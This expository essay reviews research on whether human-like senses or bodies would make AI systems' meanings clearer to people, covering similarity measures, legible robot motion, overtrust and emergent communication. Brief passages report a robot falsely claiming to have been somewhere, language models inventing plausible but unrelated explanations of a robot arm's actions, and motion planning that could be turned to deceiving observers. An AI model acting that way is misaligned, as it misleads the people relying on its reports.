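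The researchers compared four models with people on the first set of seven scales, making 28 comparisons. In 16 of these, they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons on the sensory scales and 2 of the 20 on the movement scales, and all six involved GPT-4. So a model might do well at rating how exciting people find a flower, but worse at rating how much they experience it by smell.

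The models that had learned from images were closer to people on the scales related to vision, as we would expect if senses matter. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the images. All four models are several generations old.

Xu and colleagues asked the models how exciting human beings find each word, so the models' answers were predictions about people. Someone who had never danced might be bad at predicting how much others associate the word "waltz" with their feet, but would still use the word correctly in conversation. Low agreement on these scales suggests that a model lacks some knowledge about human experience. We would need other evidence to know whether its sentences about flowers or dancing mislead anyone.

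### Colour, cloth and beauty

Text contains more information about the senses than one might expect. Marjieh and colleagues (2023) asked people and GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours were. The people saw the colours, while the models received the colours' web codes. *TouchAI* (Zhong, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' ratings correlated with people's, and that GPT-4 could also interpret some judgments of sound and taste.

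Touch is harder than colour to put into text because there is no standard number for "soft" like the codes for colours. Zhong and colleagues tested a language model's grasp of touch with a guessing game. Forty people each put their hands into a black box and felt two pieces of cloth. The system had information about one, and the participant described how the other felt different. The system turned the description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then had up to five tries to guess which of 20 textiles was the best match.

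Zhong and colleagues report some agreement between the system and the participants, but the agreement varied a lot by textile. The system did well with silk satin and badly with cotton denim. It averaged about 4.5 guesses per round (362 guesses over 80 rounds). A player guessing at random from the same textiles, without repeats, would also average about 4.5, so the system must have failed often enough to cancel out its success with silk satin.

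Judgments of beauty might also depend on interoception, the sensing of one's own internal state, since a picture can give people a feeling in the stomach. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) builds on an earlier study in which more than 500 people looked at pictures, rated their beauty, and reported their emotions and where in the body they felt something. Abe and colleagues put comparable questions about 347 pictures to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were frontier models in June 2025.

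The models' ratings averaged about 1.3 points higher than people's on a nine-point scale, but otherwise rose almost one for one with the human average. Individual people differed more from each other than from any of the models. People and models both associated beauty with joy and admiration, and its absence with disgust and confusion. They differed on a few emotions, such as awe, which only the models associated with beauty.

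People's and models' answers about the body were much less alike. When people found a picture more beautiful, they reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen and nowhere else. Most of the models' answers showed no such link. Instead, the models tended to report weaker sensations in the hands and feet for the more beautiful pictures. The models have no bodies, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. A magazine could probably use one of these models to choose an attractive cover, but not to predict where in their bodies readers would feel something.

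A system can therefore predict a human judgment well without sharing the bodily feelings that accompany it. People who want to give machines human-like bodies need examples where the lack of those feelings makes the judgment itself wrong.

### How to measure whether two representations match

A representation is the internal pattern by which a brain or a neural network encodes something. Two networks can encode a rose in completely different numbers, so researchers compare which things each system treats as similar instead of comparing the numbers directly. Kim and colleagues did this with piles of cards. Xu and colleagues used ratings and a common method called representational similarity analysis.

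Suppose a person and a model each rate three words for smell and taste, from 0 to 5. The person gives pasta 2 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles 2 and 4, and a rose 5 and 0. The model gives pasta 3 and 4, noodles 1 and 4, and a rose 4 and 1. Each word is then a point on a graph, and the distance between two points measures how different the words are. For the person, the distance between pasta and a rose is √((2 − 5)² + (5 − 0)²), or about 5.8.

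| Pair | Distance for the person | Distance for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Noodles and rose | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Pasta and rose | 5.8 | 3.2 |

The last step is to compare the order of the distances. The person and the model both place pasta and noodles closest together, but they rank the other two pairs in opposite orders. The usual formula for a rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here the differences are 0, 1 and 1, so the similarity is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. To compare a brain with a network, researchers replace the ratings with activity measured while each processes the same pictures or words.

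With this method, Xu and colleagues again found that the models were most similar to people on the scales that involved no particular sense or movement. For the two OpenAI models, similarity was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales but about 0.2 lower on the movement scales. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both. So the apparent gap between models and people depends partly on the model and partly on the measure.

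A high score can also hide a serious difference. A second model could agree with the person about taste but reverse every smell rating, giving pasta and noodles 3 and the rose 0. The distances between items would all match the person's, so the similarity would be 1, even though the model treats roses as having no smell.

Some other methods fit many adjustable values to translate one system's activity into the other's. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that such a flexible translation can make two systems look alike when they differ in important ways. Averaging scores over many pictures or brain areas can have the same effect.

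### Two explanations for why representations match

Neural networks with different designs and training often have strikingly similar representations. Similarities also appear between networks that process images and networks that process text, and between artificial networks and human brains. Researchers disagree about why, and the answer bears on whether giving an AI our senses would bring its concepts closer to ours.

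In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues suggest that capable systems become alike because they all learn about the same world. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same objects, and a system that learns enough from either will work out what the objects are. As Bosch and colleagues describe the hypothesis, every system with enough data and capacity should arrive at the same representation, whatever its design or type of input. On this view, any remaining differences are mostly errors that better systems will not make.

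Bosch and colleagues propose that systems' representations match to the extent that the systems developed under overlapping constraints. They call this the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, after Uexküll's concept. An animal's constraints include its senses, means of acting, goals and energy supply, and a network's include its design, training data and training task. They don't think a bigger brain and more data would give a bee human representations.

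Their main evidence is that the differences between systems follow patterns, which suggests adaptation rather than random error. For example, many image networks recognise objects mostly by texture, while people rely more on shape. Kim and colleagues' data also fit this view. The blind group's colour piles bore little resemblance to the sighted group's, but they partly followed biological relatedness, which the sighted group's did not, so they were not random. A supporter of Huh could reply that the blind participants lacked data about colour and were filling the gap with their best guess. The same supporter would also expect the high agreement on shape, which the two groups learned about in such different ways.

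If Bosch and colleagues are right, the resemblance between networks and human brains needs an explanation. They attribute it to the material used to train the networks in these studies, since people took the photographs, chose what to photograph and named the categories. The studies may therefore show only that systems trained on human material resemble humans. To test this, researchers would have to train networks on very different material, such as smells or the echoes that bats use.

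The two hypotheses partly overlap. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, since an animal can detect a solid obstacle by sight, touch, whiskers or echoes. Both hypotheses are hard to refute. If two very different systems match, Bosch and colleagues can say that the systems' constraints overlap at a deeper level. Huh and colleagues can explain a mismatch between two capable systems by saying that neither is capable enough yet. For present systems, the patterned differences favour Bosch and colleagues' hypothesis, but they don't show what would happen with much more capable ones.

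### What would human-like senses change?

A developer could give an AI cameras limited to the colours we see, microphones limited to the sounds we hear, and something like skin. According to the Platonic hypothesis, this should make little difference in the long run, because a capable system would reach the same representation with other sensors. Narrowing its senses might even slow it down by giving it less to learn from. People may not have reached the best representation themselves, in which case a system that got closer to it than we have could become less like us as it improved.

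If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, sharing our senses would bring an AI's representations closer to ours, mostly for things that those senses reveal. The match would not be complete, because the AI would still differ from us in its goals, its design, the way it learned and what it could do with its body. A language model trained on human writing would already have much of this overlap, so giving it our senses might add little.

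Researchers could test the two hypotheses by training several equally capable systems with different sensors and comparing each system's representations with people's. The results would support Bosch and colleagues if the system with human-like sensors matched people best, and Huh and colleagues if the sensors made no difference. Xu and colleagues' finding about images fits both hypotheses, because the images made the models' input more like ours and also gave them more information about the world.

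### Does a closer match help people understand?

None of these studies tests whether people correctly interpret a speaker whose senses or body differ from their own. They compare two sets of judgments or representations, and a match between these is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. When a blind participant says that hippos have fur, a sighted listener knows what he means and can tell him that he is wrong. The match was perfect for the model whose smell ratings were reversed, but a listener would still have misunderstood it.

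Sak-Wernicka (2015) comes closer to the question in *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, which tested how well blind and sighted adults recognised the intentions, feelings and beliefs of people in natural conversations. The groups differed in what they recognised, but not in their ability to reason about other minds. Sak-Wernicka attributes the difference to blind listeners having less access to clues about what others are thinking. However, the experiment varied the listener's senses, and people who deal with AI systems need to know what happens when the speaker's senses are different. Zhong and colleagues' textile game has the same limitation, because a person described the textiles and a machine guessed. So do the experiments on people born without hands, who watched others act.

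A more direct test would reverse the textile game. A blind person, a sighted person and a language model would each describe an animal without naming it, and sighted listeners would try to pick it out from a set of photographs. The researchers would record how often the listeners were right and how sure they were, because a confident mistake does more harm than a hesitant one. To test a sensory limit, they would use two equally capable versions of the same model, only one of which had human-like senses. If listeners did just as well with either version, the limit would not have made the model easier to understand, even if it had raised the similarity score.

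## Would a human-like body make an AI's meaning clearer?

A human-like body could help people understand an AI system in three ways. The system might learn words as children do, by handling the things the words refer to. Its gaze, gestures and reaching movements could show people what it was about to do. And a familiar shape might lead people to interpret it as they interpret one another, which would help only if their interpretations were right. These can occur separately. For example, people can learn to predict what a faceless factory arm will do from its movements, and a shop mannequin has a human shape but can't move or learn words.

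### Learning words through a body

*Developing embodied cognition* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds learned to call an unfamiliar object a "wug". Some of the children moved the object themselves, and how they moved it affected what they thought a wug was. If handling things shapes children's concepts, a robot that learned by handling things might form concepts more like ours.

Morse, Benitez and colleagues (2015), in *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects*, tested a small case with the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. An experimenter showed the robot one object on its left and another on its right, so it had to turn a different way to look at each. With both objects gone, the experimenter drew the robot's attention back to where one had been and said a made-up word, "modi". Later the experimenter put both objects together in a new place, said "modi"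 again and recorded which one the robot reached for.

The robot's software had one network for words, one for seen objects and one for posture, meaning the angles of the eyes, head and torso. The word and object networks had no direct connection, so the robot could link a word to an object only if it had associated both with the same posture. Over 20 runs, it picked the right object 71% of the time. In another 20 runs, it sat down or stood up only for the naming, and did no better than chance. Toddlers aged 16 months were also right 71% of the time when their posture stayed constant, and did no better than chance when it changed.

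Someone who knew how toddlers learn could have predicted the robot's mistake, which is the kind of benefit advocates of embodiment hope for. But the mistake depended on the software as well as the body. Another iCub that linked words directly to objects might have learned "modi" whether sitting or standing. A human-like body therefore makes human-like learning possible but doesn't guarantee it. The task was also very small, with one word and two objects, and a speech recogniser identified the word for the robot.

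In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue that having a body and moving it around doesn't make a machine embodied in any important sense. A robot turns inputs into outputs, just as an image classifier does, and its designers decide beforehand what can count as an input or an output. Moving around lets the robot gather its own data, but a program with a large enough dataset could learn the same things about cause and effect.

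Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that a living body takes part in its own design and upkeep. It grows, repairs itself and can develop new ways of sensing the world if these help it survive. A phone can emit increasingly urgent reminders to charge it, but if the battery runs out, the phone will still work once its owner plugs it in. The title of their paper refers to machines that copy the look of a living body without this upkeep. They conclude that a program that cannot move might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

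Beaulieu and Kriegman challenge the idea that bodies make machines more intelligent, so a robot could fail their definition of embodiment and still be easy for people to understand. A machine that met the definition might even be harder to understand. Engineers can list everything that a present-day robot senses, whereas a machine that was embodied in Beaulieu and Kriegman's sense would determine for itself, over time, what it sensed. They describe how the cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal circuits in a solution in the 1950s and got them to respond to sound, although he had not designed any part to detect it. A nurse would find it harder to work out why a machine had raised an alarm if it might have developed a sense that nobody had designed.

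### Movements that show what a robot is doing

People clearing a table together watch each other's hands to see what the other will pick up next. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that make this easier. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, so it maximises P(motion | goal), the probability of the motion given the goal. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently, so it maximises P(goal | motion so far).

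Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics. They assume that people expect efficient movement. Every path has a cost C, such as its length, and the observer treats its probability as proportional to e^(−C), so that longer paths are less likely. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each goal G once the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q:

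P(G | motion so far) ∝ e^(V(S) − V(Q)) × P(G)

Here V(S) is the lowest cost of reaching G from the start, V(Q) is the lowest cost from where the hand is now, and P(G) is how likely G seemed beforehand. The observer favours the goal the hand has made the most progress towards.

Suppose a robot's hand starts 40 cm back from a line of two cups, one 10 cm left of centre and the other 10 cm right. The robot's target is the right-hand cup, but an observer initially thinks both cups are equally likely targets. Each 5 cm of path adds one penalty unit. The robot could reach straight for the cup or swing out to the right first.

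| | Straight reach | Reach that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| Hand's position when 20 cm forward | 5 cm right of centre | 15 cm right of centre |
| Distance left to the right-hand cup | 20.6 cm | 20.6 cm |
| Distance left to the left-hand cup | 25.0 cm | 32.0 cm |
| Observer's probability for the right-hand cup | 71% | 91% |
| Length of the whole path | 41.2 cm | 45.6 cm |

Both cups start 41.2 cm from the hand. Halfway through the straight reach, the hand is 20.6 cm closer to the right-hand cup and 16.2 cm closer to the left-hand one. The difference of 4.4 cm is 0.88 units of cost, which gives odds of e^0.88, or about 2.4 to 1, in favour of the right-hand cup. Swinging out is more legible, because it raises the odds to nearly 10 to 1, but it also makes the path 4.4 cm longer. This makes the reach less predictable, since an observer who already knew the goal would consider the longer path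 less than half as likely as the straight one.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether this holds. The participants watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human with the head cropped out. Some stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Other participants, who knew the goal, rated how well each movement matched what they had imagined. They rated the predictable movements 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both effects were statistically small.

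People could infer the dot's goal even though it had no arms, face or eyes. Legible movement, which is meant to make a goal clear, had a strong advantage for both the dot and the robot HERB, but a weaker one for the human. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that they lose confidence when a person moves even slightly oddly. If so, a very human-like robot would have less room to exaggerate its movements for clarity.

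An unfamiliar body can make movements hard to predict. HERB's supposedly predictable reach matched people's expectations no better than its legible one. Five more people each gave a different answer when asked how they thought HERB would reach. One thought it would move a single joint at a time, and another expected it to push against the second object for support. People mostly expected the human and the dot to move in a straight line. A familiar body may therefore help people predict a movement when they know its goal, although a very simple body seems to help too.

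Exaggerating the dot's swing also helped only up to a point. In a further test, people who saw the first half of the most extreme path were less confident about the goal than people who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people fill tea orders beside a real robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, participants inferred the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. They didn't finish the whole order significantly sooner, partly because some looked back at the robot to check.

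The robot also made a third kind of movement, which avoided collisions but took no account of the observer. A partly random algorithm generated the paths, and the researchers deliberately picked confusing ones. Several participants saw intentions in them, which shows that people can badly misread even a robot arm. These participants said that the robot was searching before it chose, had its own agenda, or had "tricked me". A couple rated this version the most intelligent of the three.

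The studies of legible motion are unusual in measuring whether people interpreted a machine correctly. Their results are good evidence that movement can make a robot's immediate goal clearer, such as which cup it is reaching for. But the movement doesn't show why the robot is reaching for that cup, or what it means when it calls a cup "clean". Observers must also be considering the real goal as a possibility, and they may not be if the robot is reaching for a spoon behind the cups. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) also notes that the same mathematics extends to deception, so a planner could lead people to infer the wrong cup.

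### What people read into a human-like shape

*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) cites evidence that robots explain themselves more clearly through their bodies than through words alone, and that people often find humanoid robots easier to understand. It also warns that a badly designed body can lead to misinterpretation.

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested the effect of appearance alone. They showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: a Toyota machine with a single arm, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. Participants read about chores the robot had done and wrote the explanations they would expect from it. They assumed the robot had a mind, for example by mentioning what it knew or wanted, in 64% of explanations for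 the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Appearance made a difference, but participants assumed a mind in most explanations for all three robots.

This may often be harmless. "It saw creases in the fabric" is reasonable to say of a robot with a camera that has just ironed a shirt. But participants were also less likely to expect a more human-like robot to say that it had acted because the user asked it to. That could mislead the owner of a robot that was only following an instruction. The study was exploratory, and Kopecka and Such did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, so this last result needs to be replicated.

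The best-known example of people trusting a robot too much involves a machine that hardly looked human. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant to a room, then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the participant had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, though half had just seen it navigate badly. In further trials, some people followed it even when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

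In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled a robot that had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side and lit-up "arms" for pointing. The paper suggests that people saw the robot as an authority figure. The sign may have influenced them more than the arms did, so the experiment is weak evidence about human-like shape. But it shows that people may keep relying on a machine after seeing it fail.

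Schoolchildren showed a similar tendency with a social robot in *Sense and Sensibility* (2025). They answered true-or-false questions, heard the robot's answers and could then change their own. In 117 of the 139 cases where a student disagreed with the robot, the student switched to its answer. The robot was wrong in 34 of those cases. Switching was usually a good idea, but the students did not reliably notice when the robot was wrong. They were more likely to follow it when it seemed certain, or if they had more experience of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

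The evidence on how a body alone affects trust is mixed. *Botson* (2026), a paper on a low-cost research robot, cites Kaplan and colleagues, who note that a human-like body has a large effect on how much people trust an AI. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared a voice with a virtual human on a screen and found that the body did not increase trust. Average trust was 7.5 out of 10 for the voice and 7.05 for the virtual human, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

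A robot's manner may also affect how much people trust it. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve puzzles with a robot called Misty, which used a language model for conversation. One version only answered questions and checked in after silences. The other offered encouragement and help, with remarks such as "You're asking great questions!" People's trust in the encouraging version was 67 on a 100-point scale, compared with 39 for the other, but their accuracy on the puzzles did not differ significantly.

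That result comes from 24 people, after Heron and Lau excluded five sessions in which the robot could barely understand the speaker. With all 29 included, the estimated effect was about 7 points, and the true effect could plausibly be zero. The encouraging robot also gave more useful guidance, so some of the extra trust may have been justified. Both versions had the same body, so the body cannot explain the difference.

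People respond to a warm manner even when a system has no body. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 conversations between 115 people and chatbots. People found chatbots more human-like and more trustworthy when they were warmer or seemed better at understanding the user's perspective. A body gives a system more ways to be charming. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), people who talked to a Pepper robot that used a language model found its gestures and voice especially powerful. A familiar body could therefore add to people's confidence in a system without helping them interpret it, particularly if its designers have also made it friendly.

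### How developers join a language model to a robot

Most robots that hold conversations today use separate systems for language and movement. In one common design, a language model trained on text receives a request such as "bring me a clean cup", along with a description of the room or camera images, and breaks the request into steps. It then chooses from a list of skills, such as "go to the shelf" and "grasp the cup". A separate motor controller carries out each skill by working out how the joints should move and correcting the movement many times a second.

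A newer design, the vision-language-action model, puts more of this into one network. Developers take a network already trained on text and images and train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks, so that its outputs can control a robot's movements. This second stage changes the weights, so experience with a body can alter what the network learned from text. But the network acquired its initial concepts without that body, and its training data usually contains far more writing than robot recordings.

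The robot Misty shows how loosely a body can be connected to what words mean to an AI. Misty recorded sound, spoke, moved and changed its facial expression, while an external computer interpreted speech and decided what to say and do. Heron and Lau could presumably have used the same language model in a differently shaped robot, or in a speaker on a shelf, without changing what the word "heavy" meant to the model.

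This separation can make a robot's words misleading. If the planner produces the sentence "I'll put the glass down gently", a listener will expect a soft landing. But unless the developers have linked "gently" to the controller's settings, the arm may use its usual force. If someone asks why the arm stopped halfway, the language model needs a record from the controller to answer correctly. Without one, it may give a plausible reason that is unrelated to what happened.

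*See You Later, Alligator* (2025) describes a participant who asked a robot that used a language model whether it was the one she saw when she walked past a certain building. The robot replied, "Yes, that's likely me." The paper gives this as an example of the ethical risks of such systems, and advises researchers to warn participants afterwards that the answers may be inaccurate. The same claim would have been absurd from a chatbot in a browser, but the robot's body made it believable because a physical robot could have been at that building.

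### Would training in a body from the start be different?

An advocate of embodiment can reply that these robots are a poor test, because a body can shape concepts only if it is there while they form. A child spends about a year dropping things, spilling things and failing to reach things before she says much, so her first words refer to things she has already experienced. A language model that gets an arm after training on millions of books has learned in the opposite order.

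The reply is reasonable, and Morse and colleagues' robot shows that the approach can work on a small scale. The robot began each run with no learned links between words, objects and postures, and after learning one word it could recognise the named object in a new place. But holding a conversation takes much more than learning one word. Cannell's much more ambitious attempt, in which agents would grow up with virtual bodies in a simulated world, is only a proposal.

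There is also reason to doubt that starting with a body would change word meanings much. Vannuscorps and Caramazza's work on action verbs suggests that people can understand "shovel" without ever having shovelled. Their participants had lived in human bodies and watched others use their hands, which gave them a large advantage over a language model, but they understood the verbs without the experience that the argument treats as essential.

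Developers would also have to decide whether and when to give the robot human writing. Withholding it until the robot had learned from its body would require a very long period of physical learning. Without any human writing, the robot would lack the main thing that makes language models intelligible now. A warehouse worker might understand such a robot perfectly when it called a crate heavy, but be unable to discuss her contract with it.

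## Would restricting an AI's senses make its words easier to interpret?

A warehouse worker who wants to know what a robot means by calling a crate "heavy" can lift it herself. If the robot also had a word for crates that leak a gas she can't smell, she couldn't check that word with her own senses. She might hear it many times without working out what the crates had in common, and she couldn't tell when the robot had got it wrong. Removing the gas detector would get rid of the puzzling word, but the robot would no longer notice leaks.

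### A word for hot stones

Suppose eight stones lie on a table, four red and four blue, and two of each colour are hot. A person looking at them can see their colours but not which ones are hot. An AI with a heat sensor says "zib" for each hot stone and "not zib" for the others.

Someone trying to learn the word by watching hears it for two red stones and two blue ones. Information theory provides a measure of how much this tells her. The mutual information between two things is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. For the colour C and the word M:

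I(C;M) = Σ p(c,m) log₂ [ p(c,m) / (p(c) × p(m)) ]

Here p(c,m) is the probability that a stone picked at random has colour c and gets the label m. Each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4, which equals p(c) × p(m), so every logarithm is log₂ 1, or 0. The word therefore carries 0 bits about colour, but it carries 1 bit about heat because every hot stone is a zib and no cold stone is.

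Without its heat sensor, the AI perceives only colour, so its word can convey only colour. If it says "zib" for the red stones, the word carries 1 bit about colour, the most possible with two equally common colours, and the listener will soon learn what it means. But the AI can no longer warn her that half of the stones will burn her.

A partial overlap between heat and colour may be more dangerous than no overlap. Suppose three of the four hot stones are red. "Zib" now carries about 0.19 bits about colour, and a listener who takes it to mean "red" will be right about six of the eight stones. She may think she has learned the word and dismiss the other two cases as the AI's mistakes.

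The AI could help her without losing its sensor by telling her that "zib" means "hot". Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, argues that language evolved because it let people acquire categories through instruction, while other species have to rely on trial and error. A word that is nearly impossible to learn by watching may therefore be easy to learn from a definition, if the AI has other words the listener already knows. She would still need a thermometer or a thermal camera to check whether the AI was using the word correctly.

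### What a missing sensor rules out

The stones illustrate a general limit called the data-processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, S the data that a system's sensors deliver, and M the message the system produces. If M depends on W only through S, then:

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;S)

The message cannot carry more information about the world than the sensors took in, however cleverly the system processes their data. To see why, split the information that S and M together carry about W in two ways:

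I(W;S,M) = I(W;S) + I(W;M|S) = I(W;M) + I(W;S|M)

The vertical bar means "given". Someone who already knows S learns nothing more about W from M, so I(W;M|S) is 0. That leaves I(W;M) = I(W;S) − I(W;S|M), and the last term cannot be negative.

The colour and heat of a randomly picked stone together make up 2 bits of information. An AI with only a camera receives just the colour bit, so no message from it can carry more than 1 bit about the stone.

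This limits what a system can report, but not how it represents or infers things. Suppose the stones also differ in size, with two large and two small stones of each colour. An AI with an ordinary camera could use "zib" for the large red stones and the small blue ones. A person can see both properties, but the word carries 0 bits about colour alone and 0 bits about size alone, so she will find no pattern if she checks one property at a time. Real image networks can depend on far more complicated combinations. If an AI had human-like senses, a listener could perceive the evidence for its words but might still not recognise it.

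### How prior knowledge weakens the restriction

The limit applies to everything a system has ever taken in, and developers may forget some of the ways information reaches it. An AI with a camera and no heat sensor might watch someone lift a stone out of a fire with tongs. If it has read about fires, it can say that the stone is hot. The camera supplies information about heat, and the AI's training lets it use that information. Blind people can know that ostriches have feathers in a similar way.

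An AI can also learn facts about these particular stones from text, such as a note saying that the blue ones have just come out of a kiln, and it may have read that note during training. If K is what the system retains from training, the limit becomes I(W;M) ≤ I(W;S,K). A language model has read so much that K is very large, so removing one sensor may only slightly reduce what it can say.

This makes the restriction less harmful, since the AI can still give some warnings, but also less useful. When the AI says "hot", the listener doesn't know whether it saw the tongs, read the note or guessed. An AI with a heat sensor would at least have one consistent basis for the word. Taking the sensor away from a model that already knows the word "hot" may therefore make a familiar word less reliable. To stop the AI from talking about heat at all, a developer would also have to withhold knowledge of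 heat, which is much more drastic.

### Inventing words with the same eyes

Many experiments have examined how artificial agents that start with no words develop a shared vocabulary. In *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (2005), Steels and Belpaeme simulated groups of ten agents that all perceived colour in exactly the same way, so their study tests whether identical senses are enough for agents to agree on words.

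In each round, two agents looked at the same four colour chips, drawn from a set of 1,269. The speaker chose a chip, found a colour category that fitted it and none of the others, and said its word for that category. The hearer pointed to the chip it thought the speaker meant. If the hearer was wrong, the speaker pointed to the right one. Both agents then adjusted their words and categories. Over 10,000 rounds, their success rate rose to about 90%.

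Steels and Belpaeme also had agents learn to tell the chips apart on their own, without talking. These agents became almost perfect at it, but each divided up the colours differently. By the researchers' measure, the average distance between two agents' categories was more than 9 within a silent group, and between 0.3 and 0.6 among agents that talked to one another. When the colours came from photographs of landscapes or city streets, the silent agents' categories were closer together but still differed. Steels and Belpaeme concluded that categories learned without language diverge too much to support communication afterwards.

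Even with identical eyes, the agents therefore had to correct one another. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020) describes a similar game in which agents invent and copy words but never adjust them. Their categories never align, and their vocabularies become enormous. This suggests that, for an AI with human-like cameras, learning from people where "red" ends and "orange" begins could matter more than the cameras.

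Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objected that the simulation left out much of the important variation in how people categorise colours. Steels and Belpaeme themselves mention that 15–20% of Caucasian women may have the genes for a fourth kind of colour receptor. These women use the same colour words as everyone else, and few people notice any difference, so a modest mismatch in perception evidently does little harm to communication. *Learning Color Words Is Slow* (2005) objected that the game models fast learning, whereas children learn colour words slowly. A person learning an AI's unfamiliar word might also learn slowly, because nobody would reliably show them what it meant after a mistake.

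### Inventing words with different senses

Later experiments gave the agents different senses. In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) had one agent hear a sound, such as a dog barking, and send a string of ones and zeros to a partner that had to pick the matching picture. They compared these pairs with pairs in which both agents worked with sound.

| Length of message | Sender hears, receiver sees | Both hear |
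|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 34% | 36% |
| 5 digits | 70% | 87% |
| 10 digits | 81% | 82% |
| 50 digits | 85% | 87% |

The score gap between pairs with different senses and pairs that shared a sense was large only when messages were five digits long. The gaps for longer messages were small and may be due to chance, since the scores of pairs that shared a sense varied by about five points between 5 and 50 digits with no clear trend. Agents with different senses could apparently say the same thing but needed longer messages. The receivers in these pairs were less certain of their choices, even with 50 digits.

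Pitzer and Mihai then took a sender that had learned to communicate with a seeing partner and paired it with a hearing one. Although the two now shared a sense, their accuracy was only 9.2%, no better than guessing. Training together raised it to 53% after two passes through the data and 84% after 100, but the sender's accuracy with its old partner fell from 82.5% to 71.2%.

People would have had trouble decoding the messages too. Changing a single digit could reduce accuracy for one kind of object to the level of guessing, but that digit's meaning depended on the digits around it.

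Agents can also differ in how they process what they see. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) gave two agents slightly different crops of the same photographs. Each agent used a fixed visual encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The agents took turns proposing captions made of five arbitrary symbols. The listener was more likely to adopt a caption if it fitted the listener's view of the picture better than the caption the listener would have used.

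After training, the researchers tested whether each agent could understand the other's captions. They also compared the encoders using representational similarity analysis, in which a score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Encoders | Similarity | Right picture from a caption | Right caption from a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 75.5% | 92.3% |
| Larger and smaller versions of one design | 0.42 | 62.0% | 87.6% |
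| Trained by different methods | 0.07 | 35.5% | 59.0% |

With ten options to choose from, guessing would score about 10%. Results varied a good deal between the three runs per pairing, but agents clearly understood each other worse when their encoders were less alike. The least similar pair also ended up with fewer and vaguer captions, which suited one agent's way of seeing better than the other's.

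This is some of the best evidence that differences in perception make words harder to interpret. But it doesn't support restricting an AI's sensors, because the agents saw the same photographs. The mismatch came from how their networks processed the pixels, so limiting an AI's cameras to human vision wouldn't remove it.

Ochiai and colleagues also tried letting the listener accept every caption. The two agents' captions still resembled each other, but the number of different captions fell from about 91 to between three and four. The agents agreed mainly because they described almost everything the same way.

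Agents can sometimes share words even when their sensors are entirely different. *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on computer-generated scenes, wine samples and card transactions. For each word, an agent stored a typical value for each of its own sensors and a weight for how much that sensor mattered. One agent could therefore recognise a kind of wine by its sugar and another by its alcohol, and both could use the same word for it. The researchers report that the method still works when sensors break or when agents have different sets of sensors.

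It can only work if the sensors' readings are correlated. In the stones example, you can't infer heat from colour, which makes it the worst case for a listener. In ordinary life, hidden properties usually come with some visible sign, such as the gas flame under a hot pan.

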